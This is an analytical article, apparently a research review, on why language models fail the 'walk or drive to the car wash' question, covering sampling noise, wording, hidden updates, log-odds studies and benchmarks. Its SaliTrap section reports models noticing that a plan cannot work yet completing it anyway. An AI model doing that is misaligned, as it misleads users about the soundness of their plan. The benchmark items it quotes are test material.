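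Rounding changes a reply only when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one hardware setup. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two replies diverged from there. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran each prompt 50 times on several small models and found sizable variation in tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, but very little near 0 or 1.

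This pattern follows from the formula for token probabilities. With two possible tokens, a small change *δ* in the log-odds changes a probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)*δ*. If *δ* is 0.05, a probability of 50% changes by about 1.25 percentage points, while one of 99% changes by about 0.05 points.

Long replies contain more near-ties, and an early difference can change the rest of the reasoning. Yuan and colleagues tested small models on competition mathematics with 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. The standard deviation in accuracy was about nine percentage points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long reasoning, and below two for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not. More precise arithmetic removed this variation for both models.

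Rounding is therefore unlikely to explain much of the variation in Opper's retest. It could change the answer of a model that is almost evenly split, or one that reasons at length before answering, but it could not reverse a preference as strong as Qwen3-4B's. Ordinary sampling is enough to explain scores such as 5/10 and 7/10.

Setting the temperature to zero is not a good way to measure reliability either. In Li and colleagues' setup, it would make Qwen3.5-27B choose "walk" almost every time, hiding its one-in-ten chance of being right. Some developers do not offer the setting for their reasoning models, as Rabanser and colleagues note, and where it is available, developers do not promise identical output. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites Google's documentation, which describes its models' output at this setting as mostly deterministic.

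### Wording, settings and silent updates

Many apparent changes of answer occur because something other than chance differs between runs, often the wording of the question. Li and colleagues used probability scores, which involve no random draw, so any difference between phrasings comes from the words. When they asked whether to drive or walk to a tire shop to replace a flat tire, Qwen3-8B scored the right answer higher on four of six phrasings and the wrong one higher on the other two.

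A small rewording may also have helped in one session on Opper's AI Roundtable, where the question ended, "Should I walk to the car wash or take my car?" All six models chose to take the car, including GPT-5.4, which had recommended walking in Horrocks's tests of ChatGPT in March and May 2026. The phrase "take my car" may have helped because it presents the car as something to bring along, but the product and date also differed from those in Horrocks's tests.

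The instructions around a question can affect the answer more than chance does. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 the 100-meter question 20 times with each of three system prompts in March 2026. The model answered correctly 0, 6 and 20 times, respectively. The first two prompts came from the same interview-coaching product and differed only in the user profile. Jo then ran the third prompt another 100 times and got 100 correct answers, which supports a claim of about 97% reliability for that model with that prompt.

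Jo began the study because the coaching product sometimes answered "drive" and sometimes "walk", with no visible pattern. One cause was a programming error in the product, not the model. The product searched for stored answers to common interview questions, and it treated "should i walk or drive" as a near match for "tell me about yourself" because both are 22 characters long. When Jo asked again after fixing this and three other bugs, the product recommended walking.

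Settings can also change without the user choosing them. Jo notes that setting a temperature for Claude Sonnet 4.6 through the developer interface switches off its thinking mode, so a tester who tries to control one source of variation changes another. Some products set a model's thinking time automatically. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Horrocks reports that on May 3, 2026, Grok 4.3 failed in automatic mode after two seconds of thought, but passed in fast mode after four seconds and in expert mode after 23. Each result comes from a single run, so the difference may be due to chance.

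Products may also add personal information. Horrocks's first runs in Microsoft Copilot drew on material from the user's workspace, so in later runs Horrocks told it to ignore such material. An assistant with memory could similarly give different answers to two people, or to the same person on different days.

Finally, a company may change a model without changing its name. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They sent each service a very short prompt, asked for a single token and watched for lasting shifts in its probabilities. They detected 36 likely changes among the 147 services at six of the providers. The method can detect very slight retraining, but it can't distinguish a change to the model from a change to the software or hardware that runs it. Many of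 the changes may not have affected the advice users would get.

Distinguishing an update from chance requires repeated runs. Horrocks attributes DeepSeek R1's improvement between April 27 and May 3 to an update, but a model with an unchanged 50% success rate would give one right and one wrong answer in half of all pairs of runs.

Hidden changes also make the *p*^*k* calculation less reliable, because it assumes that runs are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that if all the runs in a test share some condition that varies from test to test, the chance of passing them all is at least as high as *p*^*k* and can be much higher. Suppose that a service always answers correctly on half of all days and is right 60% of the time on the others. Its average accuracy is 80%, which gives an 11% chance of passing ten independent runs, but it would pass ten runs on a single day about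 half the time. Spreading the runs over several days makes this kind of error less likely.

### Identical answers from four GPT versions

On May 3, with thinking off, ChatGPT's four options from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 all gave the same wrong answer rather than varying at random. Each reply ended, "At that distance, walking is the clear winner." Horrocks says a retest on a new account confirmed this, but does not say how many times each option was run.

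If these were four different models sampling in the usual way, their matching answers are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The passage that Horrocks quotes is 19 words long, perhaps 25 tokens. If each token had a 90% chance of matching that text, one run would reproduce the passage about 7% of the time, and three more runs would all match the first about once in 2,700 tries. With a 99% chance per token, they would all match nearly half the time. Thinking Machines found that one model at temperature zero can repeat itself for 102 tokens, but this does not explain why four models would choose the same words.

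Horrocks's explanation is that the four names led to one shared source of answers. ChatGPT may have sent every request with thinking off to the same model, whichever version the user had picked. That model would also need to have been nearly certain of each word or to have run at a very low temperature. ChatGPT may instead have stored a reply to a question that thousands of people were typing in, and returned it without running a model. The version menu may also have had no effect, which would look the same to a user.

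GPT-5.2's correct answer in Microsoft Copilot fits all of these explanations, because Copilot is a different product and Horrocks's added instructions would have kept the question from matching a stored one.

Further tests could narrow down the cause. If ChatGPT was returning a stored reply, repeating the question added no evidence, but changing a few words of it should produce a new answer. If one model was behind all four names, the options should give similar answers to many different questions. Requesting each model by name through OpenAI's developer interface would show whether the four give the same wording. Until someone runs these tests, the report is one person's observation of one product on one day, and weak evidence about how reliable any of the four models is.

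## How a stated distance outweighs an unstated requirement

The wrong answers in Opper's test all gave the short distance as a reason for walking. A tester can check whether the distance produced these answers by changing it. Li and colleagues did this in 2026 with the same seven models whose log-odds they had measured at 100 meters. All seven are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Five came from Alibaba (Qwen3-4B, 8B, 14B and 32B, and Qwen3.5-27B) and two from OpenAI (GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B). The number before "B" in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

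### Scoring a preference without sampling

The study's score is the log-odds of the two answers:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favors walking and a negative one favors driving. Each extra point multiplies the odds of walking by about 2.7. Li and colleagues calculate the score from the model's probabilities for the two answers right after "Final:". If an answer spans several tokens, they multiply the probability of each token given the ones before it. If the same answer can be split into tokens in more than one way, they add the probabilities of the different splits.

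When the car wash was 100 meters away, six models favored walking, with averages over the six phrasings from +2.2 to +13.8. Only GPT-OSS-120B favored driving, with an average of −2.4. Larger models did not always do better, since Qwen3-14B favored walking more strongly (+12.0) than Qwen3-8B (+4.7).

### Does the requirement decide the answer or only shift it?

Li and colleagues then varied the distance to the car wash and to a coffee shop over 14 values from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, each about twice the one before. Only the customer has to get to a coffee shop, so the sensible answer there does depend on the distance. The coffee shop scores show how distance affects a model's answers when the trip has no hidden constraint.

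If the need to bring the car decided the matter, the car wash score would stay below zero at every distance. If it were only one input among several, the car wash curve would follow the coffee shop curve, shifted down by some amount *c*:

s(car wash, *d*) ≈ s(coffee shop, *d*) − *c*

On this second account, a model recommends driving to the car wash only at distances where its preference for walking to a coffee shop is smaller than *c*.

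The results fit the second account much better. The two curves had similar shapes in every model, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.97. The average shift ranged from 2.0 to 10.1 log-odds across models. The six models that failed at 100 meters switched to driving only somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

The destination did affect these models' answers. A shift of 2.0 makes the odds of driving about seven times higher, and a shift of 10.1 makes them about 24,000 times higher. At short distances, even these shifts were too small to outweigh the preference for walking. A model that switches from walking to driving at one kilometer would tell someone to walk 800 meters to a car wash without the car. It would correctly recommend driving to a car wash five kilometers away, but it would also recommend driving that far for coffee, so a correct answer at long range is no evidence that a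 model has taken the requirement into account.

The correlations do not show that the shift is the same at every distance. Correlation does not depend on scale, so a car wash curve half as steep as the coffee shop curve could still correlate with it perfectly. Any two curves that fall as the distance grows will also correlate to some degree. The average shift is therefore only a rough summary of how far apart the curves are.

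The coffee shop is also an imperfect control, because it differs from a car wash in more than the hidden constraint. The words "car" and "drive" often appear together, so some of the shift could come from that association rather than from the need to bring the car. A trip to the car wash to buy a gift card would have been a closer comparison.

A short distance can mislead a model on one question but not on another. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues also varied the distance for someone who had to move a sofa. Qwen3-4B, which had the strongest preference for walking to the car wash, gave the right answer about the sofa at every distance. Li and colleagues suggest that models more easily take account of concrete physical limits such as size and weight. It may also matter that the sofa question mentions the sofa, whereas the speaker in the car wash question never says that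 the car has to be there.

### How GPT-OSS-120B gets the right answer

GPT-OSS-120B correctly favored driving in the car wash test because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. The need to bring the car shifted its score toward driving by only 2.5 on average, near the bottom of the range. For a coffee shop 10 meters away, its score was just +0.9. Subtracting the average shift gives an estimate of −1.6 for a car wash at the same distance, which is about an 83% chance of "drive". The measured score was −2.1, so the shift at 10 meters was somewhat larger than average.

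| GPT-OSS-120B | Score | Chance of "drive" |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee shop at 10 meters | +0.9 | 29% |
| Car wash at 10 meters, estimated from the average shift | −1.6 | 83% |
| Car wash at 10 meters, measured | −2.1 | 89% |
| Car wash at 100 meters, average of six phrasings | −2.4 | 92% |

If the coffee shop score had been +5, the same average shift would have left the car wash score at +2.5, or a 92% chance of "walk". The model would then have failed even though the requirement had the same effect on the score.

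Qwen3.5-27B, by contrast, had the largest average shift (13.4) of the six models tested in the paper's first version, yet it still favored walking to a car wash 10 meters away (+2.4). The revised paper gives smaller figures, with no shift above 10.1, but Qwen3.5-27B still fails. A model's answer to the car wash question is therefore a poor guide to how much weight it gives the requirement.

### Why the same model failed in Opper's test

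GPT-OSS-120B chose driving in only one of Opper's ten runs in February 2026. A model with a 90% chance of answering "drive" on each run would do this badly in only about one of every 100 million ten-run tests. Chance therefore cannot explain the gap between this result and the scores above, and the two tests must have measured different things.

The distance is an unlikely cause, because Opper put the car wash 50 meters away and GPT-OSS-120B favored driving at both 10 and 100 meters. The wording could matter more. Opper used one phrasing, while the score of −2.4 is an average over six phrasings, and a single phrasing can score well above or below that average.

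Hosting is another possible cause, because several companies run GPT-OSS-120B on their own servers and may set it up differently. In August 2025, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the model's scores on a mathematics test differed between hosts, and that the hosts had since fixed some of these differences. Opper reached its models through a gateway, whereas Li and colleagues ran theirs locally for the scoring. But a hosting fault would have to be severe to reduce a 90% success rate to 10%.

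Written reasoning is a more likely explanation. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, the GPT-OSS models write their reasoning before the final answer and have low, medium and high reasoning settings, with medium as the default. Opper used default settings. The log-probability test skips the written reasoning because "Final:" prompts the model to answer immediately.

Reasoning can change GPT-OSS-120B's answers a great deal. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, without tools, rose from 50.4% at the low reasoning setting to 92.5% at the high setting. On the car wash question, however, reasoning could make the answer worse if it starts from how short 50 meters is.

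The answer format may have added to the difference. *My Answer is C* (2024) tested chat-trained models on multiple-choice questions and compared the probabilities they gave to the first token of an answer with the answers they wrote out. The probabilities often did not match the written answers, and they changed more with the prompt's format. The models in that study are now old, but Li and colleagues' method depends on the same kind of probability.

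Li and colleagues' own sampled tests suggest that Opper's result was not due to chance. GPT-OSS-120B's written replies were right only 31.7% of the time on a wider set of everyday questions with presence constraints, and 48% of the time on a later, more carefully matched set. Qwen3.5-27B, which failed the log-probability test, was right 78.3% of the time on the first set. A log-probability score measures which answer is more probable before the model has written anything, and it can be a poor predictor of the advice a user would get.

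### Removing the distance or the goal

Li and colleagues also measured how the score changed when they masked the distance or the goal in the 100-meter question, replaced it with neutral words, or replaced it with something of opposite meaning. The table gives the results for the six models in the first version of the paper. A negative change is a move toward driving.

| Model | Original score | Distance masked | Distance neutral | Distance reversed | Goal masked | Goal neutral | Goal reversed |
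|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +13.8 | −14.8 | −14.9 | −30.3 | +4.9 | +7.5 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.7 | −10.9 | −5.0 | −30.3 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | +12.0 | −16.2 | −17.1 | −23.8 | +0.4 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.9 | −5.9 | −5.8 | −10.8 | −0.5 | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.2 | −3.9 | −2.7 | −7.7 | +1.6 | +2.3 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | −3.0 | −0.9 | +0.6 | −0.2 |

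Every change to the distance moved every model toward driving. Adding the effect of masking the distance to each model's original score shows that four of the six would favor driving, the right answer, if the question gave no distance. Qwen3-32B would be evenly split, and GPT-OSS-20B would still favor walking. Stating the distance is therefore enough to make most of these models answer incorrectly.

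Changing the goal usually had a much smaller effect. When neutral words replaced it, all six models' answers shifted toward walking, which is the right direction because someone who does not need to bring the car has less reason to drive.

The first version of the paper summarized these results by dividing the effect of reversing the distance by the effect of reversing the goal. By this measure, the distance was 8.7 to 38 times as influential. Li and colleagues now treat the masking experiments as qualitative. The exact ratios are unreliable because several of the goal effects are close to zero, so a small change in one of them can change the ratio enormously. The table's figures give GPT-OSS-20B a ratio of about 14 when the phrases are reversed but only 1.3 when they are masked.

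Masking also produces text that people don't normally write, so a model may react to the strangeness as well as to the missing information. Li and colleagues used three kinds of replacement to guard against this. Even with the goal removed, the question still mentions a car wash, so a reader can guess why the speaker is going. This may be why Qwen3.5-27B moved by only 2.3 when its goal was replaced with neutral words, while changing the destination to a coffee shop had a much larger effect.

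Li and colleagues also masked single words within the goal. In Qwen3-4B, the words for washing weakly favored driving, while "car" and "vehicle" favored walking, so the effects largely canceled out. The researchers took this as a sign that the model responded to keywords separately instead of inferring what "wash my car" requires. The evidence is thin, because a word can matter in combination with others even if removing it alone changes little.

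### Learned shortcuts

Distance may carry so much weight because models learn from text in which people usually walk to nearby places and drive to distant ones. Text about how a car gets to a car wash is much rarer. *BrainBench* (2026) gives this explanation for similar brainteasers, arguing that models have learned a default that is usually right and fail to apply what they know about the exception.

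Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this idea into a mathematical model and use the car wash question as an example. They suppose that a prompt activates two possible paths to an answer. One path starts from "50 meters" and treats the question as a choice based on distance. The other starts from "car wash" and asks what would make the wash possible. Under their assumptions, the odds of the wrong answer are at least roughly

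P(walk) / P(drive) ≳ [π(shortcut) / π(correct path)] × [P(walk given shortcut) / P(drive given correct path)],

where π is how common each pairing of a cue with a kind of task was in the training text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortcut is 20 times as common as the correct path and that each path is equally certain of its own answer. The model would then be at least about 20 times as likely to say "walk", which is a score of about +3.

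This result depends on Hu and colleagues' strong assumption that once a prompt has activated the two paths, nothing else in it changes their relative weight. That is close to assuming that the model will not detect which path suits the question. Hu and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail when the two cues often appear together in training and the model has learned which one matters. If so, training on discussions of the car wash question could weaken the shortcut for that question without helping with unfamiliar ones.

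The formula also fails to predict the parallel curves that Li and colleagues found, because those curves differ by a constant shift in log-odds and the formula averages the two paths' probabilities. A simpler account predicts them. A language model's score for each possible next word is roughly a sum of contributions from many internal components, and the log-odds of two single-token answers is the difference between their scores. If some components respond to the distance and others to the destination, and neither group affects the other, changing the destination will move the whole distance curve up or down by the same amount.

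Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, observed this kind of addition in a very different task, in which seven small models, with up to 7 billion parameters, had to choose the right number of closing parentheses in computer code. Some components favored the right answer across many inputs, while others worked only in narrow cases and added noise elsewhere. The models made errors when the unreliable components outweighed the reliable ones. In CodeLlama-7b, one component was right almost 100% of the time, compared with 96% for the whole model. Strengthening the most reliable components raised some models' accuracy from 0% to around 100%. A model can therefore contain a mechanism that finds the right answer and still give the wrong one, although the researchers did not test questions like the car wash one.

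Numbers may be especially likely to trigger shortcuts. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 1,145 tasks that could not work as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The more irrelevant numbers a task contained, the more often the models failed. This is only a correlation, and tasks with more numbers may also have been harder in other ways. Wu and colleagues also selected tasks on which a model had already failed, so the failure rates do not apply to ordinary questions.

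Wu and colleagues found that the models could often supply the relevant facts when asked about them outside the original task. They conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models have. However, they tested cases in which a model had already noticed the problem and then helped anyway, so their result is weaker evidence about a model that recommends walking and never mentions that the user has to bring the car.

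### Evidence from inside two models

In the log-probability study, Li and colleagues used three scenarios and measured only how the output changes with the input. They found that the effects of distance and destination roughly add together, but they did not trace any circuit inside the models, so their results don't identify the components responsible.

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, three of the same researchers (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) later studied two of the models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 100 everyday scenarios, each in one version with a hidden constraint and one without. At the end of each question, they recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the activations which version the model had been given. On scenarios left out of its training, the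 probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 50% for guessing.

The paper's title presents this as evidence that the models know the constraint. But the two versions of each scenario also differ in wording, and a probe could detect that difference even if the model had not inferred what it implies. The strength of the probe's signal was also only weakly related to how strongly each model favored the right answer.

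The researchers used activation patching to test whether the information affects the answer. They ran each model on a third version of the question that stated the constraint outright and saved the last token's activations at one layer. They then inserted these into a run on the version that left the constraint unstated. In Qwen3-14B, the average preference for the right answer rose from 1.4 to 7.8 log-odds. The same patch changed the preference by only 0.8 when the constraint did not apply, which suggests that it did more than carry over a fixed answer.

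In GPT-OSS-20B, patching changed the preference by less than 0.1. Yet this model was right 94% of the time when the question stated the constraint, so the statement must affect its answer in some other way. The researchers patched only one layer and acknowledge that patching several at once might work. Their evidence that a model can hold the relevant information without using it therefore differs between the two models. It also comes from averages over many scenarios, not from the car wash question.

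## Other everyday questions that models fail in the same way

Three larger sets of questions, all published in 2026, show that the problem models have with the car wash question extends beyond cars and car washes, and that it affects some kinds of everyday question much more than others.

### BrainBench

In March 2026, a month after the car wash question spread, Yuzhe Tang of the Georgia Institute of Technology published *BrainBench*, which has 20 categories of five questions each. Tang drew the categories from failures others had reported and from exploratory testing. Each category has a description of the tempting wrong approach, why it fails and the common knowledge that would prevent the mistake.

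The category closest to the car wash question is "implicit physical constraint". In one question, a speaker whose boat needs repairs at a dock 100 meters along the shore asks whether to walk or sail there. The boat has to be at the dock, so the answer is to sail. Other categories involve different oversights. For example, a speaker whose internet connection is down asks whether to google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider.

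Tang put the questions to eight models without a system prompt. Another model then judged whether each reply reached the right conclusion.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 80.3% | 74.0% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71.0% | 6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 69.0% | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 74.0% | 64.0% | 10.0 |
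| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27.0% | 12.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7% | 24.0% | 15.7 |

The largest difference was between generations of OpenAI's models, where GPT-5.4 scored 31 points above GPT-4o. Thinking mode added only about three points. The average gap between accuracy and consistency was 10.3 points. The two measures again ranked some models differently. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 was more accurate than GPT-5.4 but less consistent.

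Tang describes ten runs per question, but the results fit three. Ten runs of 100 questions would give 1,000 responses per model, but the results include only 300. The category scores also fit three runs. With five questions per category, ten runs would give 50 responses, so every category score would be an even percentage. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73% on implicit physical constraints, which matches 11 correct responses out of 15.

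The consistency scores depend on the number of runs. A model that answers a question correctly 80% of the time has about a 51% chance of answering correctly in all three runs and about an 11% chance in all ten. The gaps in the table would therefore probably have been larger with ten runs.

The categories varied widely in difficulty. The table shows the five hardest and the easiest, with scores averaged over the eight models.

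| Category | Typical mistake | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit physical constraint | Overlooking that an object has to be present | 40.0% |
| Wrong vantage point | Recommending a place from which the target is not visible | 40.0% |
| Semantic scope | Misreading a key word, such as taking "exactly" to mean "at least" | 50.0% |
| Default assumption | Filling in a stereotype, such as that a surgeon is a man | 51.7% |
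| Social intent | Taking a request or sarcasm literally | 56.7% |
| Scale and growth | Underestimating exponential growth | 95.0% |

Random guessing would average 50% on questions with two options, such as whether to walk or sail, which is higher than the 40% Tang calls "near chance". GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini scored 0% on implicit physical constraints, far worse than guessing, so the questions must have consistently led both models to the wrong answer. The other six models averaged about 53% in this category.

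Each category score is based on only five questions, so one unusual question can change it a lot. This is why some results look odd. For example, GPT-4o Mini had the best score of any model on nested negations (73%), and GPT-5.4 with thinking had the worst (47%).

*BrainBench* has no formal human baseline, although Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for people. That assumption calls for caution, because nearly three in ten of Rapidata's respondents got the car wash question wrong. Human answers would also help explain the three questions that every model failed on every run. The models may share a weakness, or the official answers may be debatable.

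Tang also translated the questions into Chinese to check whether the failures depended on English phrasing. Average accuracy fell only slightly, from 66.6% to 64.0%, so the difficulty is not specific to English. GPT-5.4 with thinking lost 8.3 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 without thinking gained 6.0 and reached 83.3%, the highest score in either language. Tang suggests that Chinese phrasing may disrupt shortcuts the model learned from English. But the gain is 18 more correct responses out of 300, and one such change among eight models could easily be chance.

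### HOB

*BrainBench* puts the tempting detail and the overlooked fact into a single category, so it cannot show which of them makes a question hard. The Heuristic Override Benchmark, or HOB, which Li and colleagues built, classifies them separately. It has four kinds of cue:

- closeness, such as "only 5 minutes away"
- efficiency, such as "the quickest way"
- low cost, such as "the free option"
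- a name that sounds right, such as a gas station for someone who needs tires

Any of these cues could in principle conflict with any of five kinds of hidden constraint, which gives 20 combinations. Li and colleagues found natural everyday situations for 15 of them.

HOB contains 500 prompts. The core set is 142 questions with an active hidden constraint, on which 14 models averaged 84.2%. Another 141 prompts are rewrites without the constraint, and 30 are controls in which nothing conflicts. The rest vary how strong the cue is (90 prompts) or how openly the question states the constraint (97).

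| Hidden constraint | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: an object must be at the destination | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural: a step or time window is not met | The store is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope: the business does not offer the service | A gas station does not repair tires | 83.9% |
| Capability: the chosen means cannot do the job | A person cannot carry a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
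| Validity: a precondition fails | A car cannot be driven on a flat tire | 93.3% |

Presence constraints were the hardest for 12 of the 14 models. The exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the most trouble with procedural constraints, and Grok 4.2, which scored slightly lower on scope than on presence.

A good overall score can hide this weakness. Llama 4 Scout answered 80.8% of all constraint-active questions correctly but only 29.4% of those with presence constraints. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each got about 60% on presence and about 85% overall. Judging from the published percentages, just 18 of the 142 questions tested presence, so even a very poor result on them had a limited effect on the total.

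Of the four cues, closeness misled models most often. Average accuracy was 74.0% on questions with this cue and between 83.3% and 91.2% on questions with the other three. Closeness and presence often occur together, as in the car wash question, so the results for the two are partly the same finding.

Li and colleagues wrote three versions of 19 situations, with a strong, a medium and a weak cue. In the car wash example, the car wash is 50 meters from the speaker's front door in the strong version, a ten-minute walk away in the medium version, and about two miles away in the weak version. Average accuracy rose as the cue weakened, from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3%. But most people would drive to any errand two miles away, so a correct answer to the weak version does not show that a model took the car into account.

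The models also handled some other conflicts well. In a separate log-probability test, Li and colleagues offered a choice between a suitable business and a cheaper one that could not provide the service. They varied the cheaper price from $0 to $500. Five of the six open-weight models preferred the suitable business at every price, but the sixth, GPT-OSS-20B, did so at 46% of them. All six had favored walking to the car wash in the original question, so a strong cue does not always outweigh a hidden constraint, even in these models.

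Qwen3-32B, given the correct answer and the constraint, graded HOB's free-form replies. Two people who regraded 300 replies agreed with its grades 89.7% of the time on average. Qwen3-32B was also one of the 14 models, so it graded its own replies, though it ranked only eleventh.

A more basic limit is that a model can answer constraint-active questions correctly just by favoring the more cautious option. Li and colleagues later built CORE-100, a set of closely matched pairs, to test for this.

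### SaliTrap

The right answer to the car wash question is one of the two options the speaker offers. In SaliTrap, which Wu and colleagues published in July 2026, the speaker instead asks for help with a plan that cannot work, and the right response is to point out the problem rather than carry out the task.

One of the 1,145 items, which Wu and colleagues translated from Chinese, concerns a landscaping project that needs 300 kilograms of sand. A worker will carry the sand 120 meters in an ordinary funnel with an open outlet, at most 8 kilograms at a time, for 8 yuan per trip. The speaker also gives the worker's stride length and walking rate, then asks for the number of trips, the total cost and an efficient schedule. The easy arithmetic gives 38 trips for 304 yuan, but the sand would fall out through the funnel's outlet.

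Sand in a funnel is an example of a missing prerequisite, because the tool lacks a property that the task requires. Wu and colleagues also wrote items of three other types:

- The surroundings stop a tool from working, such as a compass in a very strong magnetic field.
- The plan breaks the order of time or the limits of the body, such as studying tomorrow to raise the score on an exam from last week.
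- The speaker offers something that the rules do not accept, such as amusement park tokens at a supermarket checkout.

Items contain six numbers on average, which make the request look like an ordinary planning problem.

A judge model gave each response one of five labels. The examples in the table are invented replies to the sand question.

| Label | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
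| Strict pass | Identifies the problem and declines the task | A funnel cannot hold sand, so use a bucket. |
| Sycophantic compliance | Notices the problem early but does the task anyway | Sand may leak out of a funnel, but you would need 38 trips. |
| CoT hijacked | Works through the numbers and notices the problem only later | You need 38 trips, for 304 yuan. However, a funnel is open at the bottom. |
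| Hard fail | Does the task and never raises the problem | You need 38 trips, for 304 yuan. |
| Refusal | Declines without showing that it understands why | I cannot help with this request. |

"CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before or during its answer. Only a strict pass counts as avoiding the trap. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 12 models, at 54.8%, and eight scored below 30%.

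Models sometimes scored low even when they noticed the problem. The "noticed" column below adds the rates that Wu and colleagues published for the three labels that involve noticing it.

| Model | Noticed at some point | Avoided the trap | Noticed early but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 80% | 54.8% | 13.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | about 78% | 27.1% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 77% | 45.5% | 21.7% |
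| Kimi K2 | about 76% | 23.9% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | about 57% | 23.8% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 57% | 14.4% | 33.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | about 45% | 8.8% | 23.8% |

GLM-5.1 noticed the problem almost as often as Claude Opus 4.7 but avoided the trap only half as often. MiniMax-M2.7 usually didn't notice the problem.

Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied in 86.2% of the cases in which it recognized the trap, but that figure excludes cases in which it recognized the trap and declined the task. Including them lowers the share to about 56%, still more than three times Claude Opus 4.7's share of about 17%.

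The judge read any reasoning a model exposed as well as its answer, so a model could get the compliance label by mentioning the problem only in its reasoning. A reply that warns the user about the funnel and then works out the cost is much more useful than one that leaves out the warning.

The 12 models did worst on missing prerequisites and unsuitable surroundings, avoiding an average of 22% and 23% of these traps, compared with 31% for each of the other two types. Wu and colleagues suggest that broken rules are easier to spot because the wording of the question makes them more visible. For example, a question about paying with amusement park tokens mentions the tokens, but a question about a funnel need not mention that sand will run out of it. This order of difficulty did not hold for every model, and GPT-5.5 did better on missing prerequisites than on any other type.

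Within all four types, models failed more often when questions contained more numbers, and the increase was steepest for missing prerequisites. The pattern therefore does not arise merely because the harder types contain more numbers.

### What happened when researchers asked again

A model that notices a problem but complies anyway may have understood the problem, or may have raised a vague doubt it could not explain. To find out which, Wu and colleagues took all the sycophantic compliance cases from four models and asked the models again in three ways. Based on the published rates, there were about 150 such cases for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 500 for GLM-5.1.

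The mildest change added a hint that the task might be impossible and an instruction to judge this before answering. A stronger version told the model that the question was a deliberate trap with an impossible premise and asked it to identify and explain that premise. The last version dropped the original task and asked only about the underlying fact. For cases where the model had noticed the problem but complied anyway, the table shows how often each version led to a strict pass.

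| Model | Hint | Told that there was a trap | Asked only about the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 92.9% | 92.8% | 90.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 89.6% | 90.4% | 91.3% |

All four models corrected more than 90% of these cases when they were told that there was a trap or when the original task was removed. They could therefore usually explain the problem without being given new facts. The hint helped Claude Opus 4.6 much less than it helped the other models.

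The experiment has no condition that only repeats the original question, so some of the corrections may have come from ordinary variation between runs, though this variation is unlikely to account for rates above 90%. Being told that a problem exists also makes it easier to find. Wu and colleagues did not give the same warning with tasks that were possible, which would have shown whether the warning also made models object without good reason.

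### Why SaliTrap's failure rates are so high

Wu and colleagues deliberately searched for questions that cause failures. Experts wrote the first examples, and models generated more. Each candidate question then went to one of four models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek R1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. If that model spotted the problem too easily, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the question to hide it better. Wu and colleagues retested each question that caused a failure five times to check that the failure was not a fluke.

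This method is useful for finding weaknesses, but it makes the models look worse than a random sample of requests would. It may also distort the ranking. The researchers selected questions partly by whether four of the 12 models failed them, which probably lowered those models' scores relative to the other eight. Claude Opus 4.7 also served as a judge while the researchers were building the set, and its judgments may have favored its own answers.

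The 1,145 items are not fully independent either. Wu and colleagues kept up to five versions of each situation, so there may be as few as 229 distinct ones. All 12 models failed 207 of the items, but some of these could be variants of the same few problems. As with *BrainBench*, there are no human scores for comparison.

### SimpleBench

SimpleBench does have human scores, as well as results for newer models. Its more than 200 multiple-choice questions cover space and time, social situations and trick wording. Each has six options, so random guessing would score about 17%.

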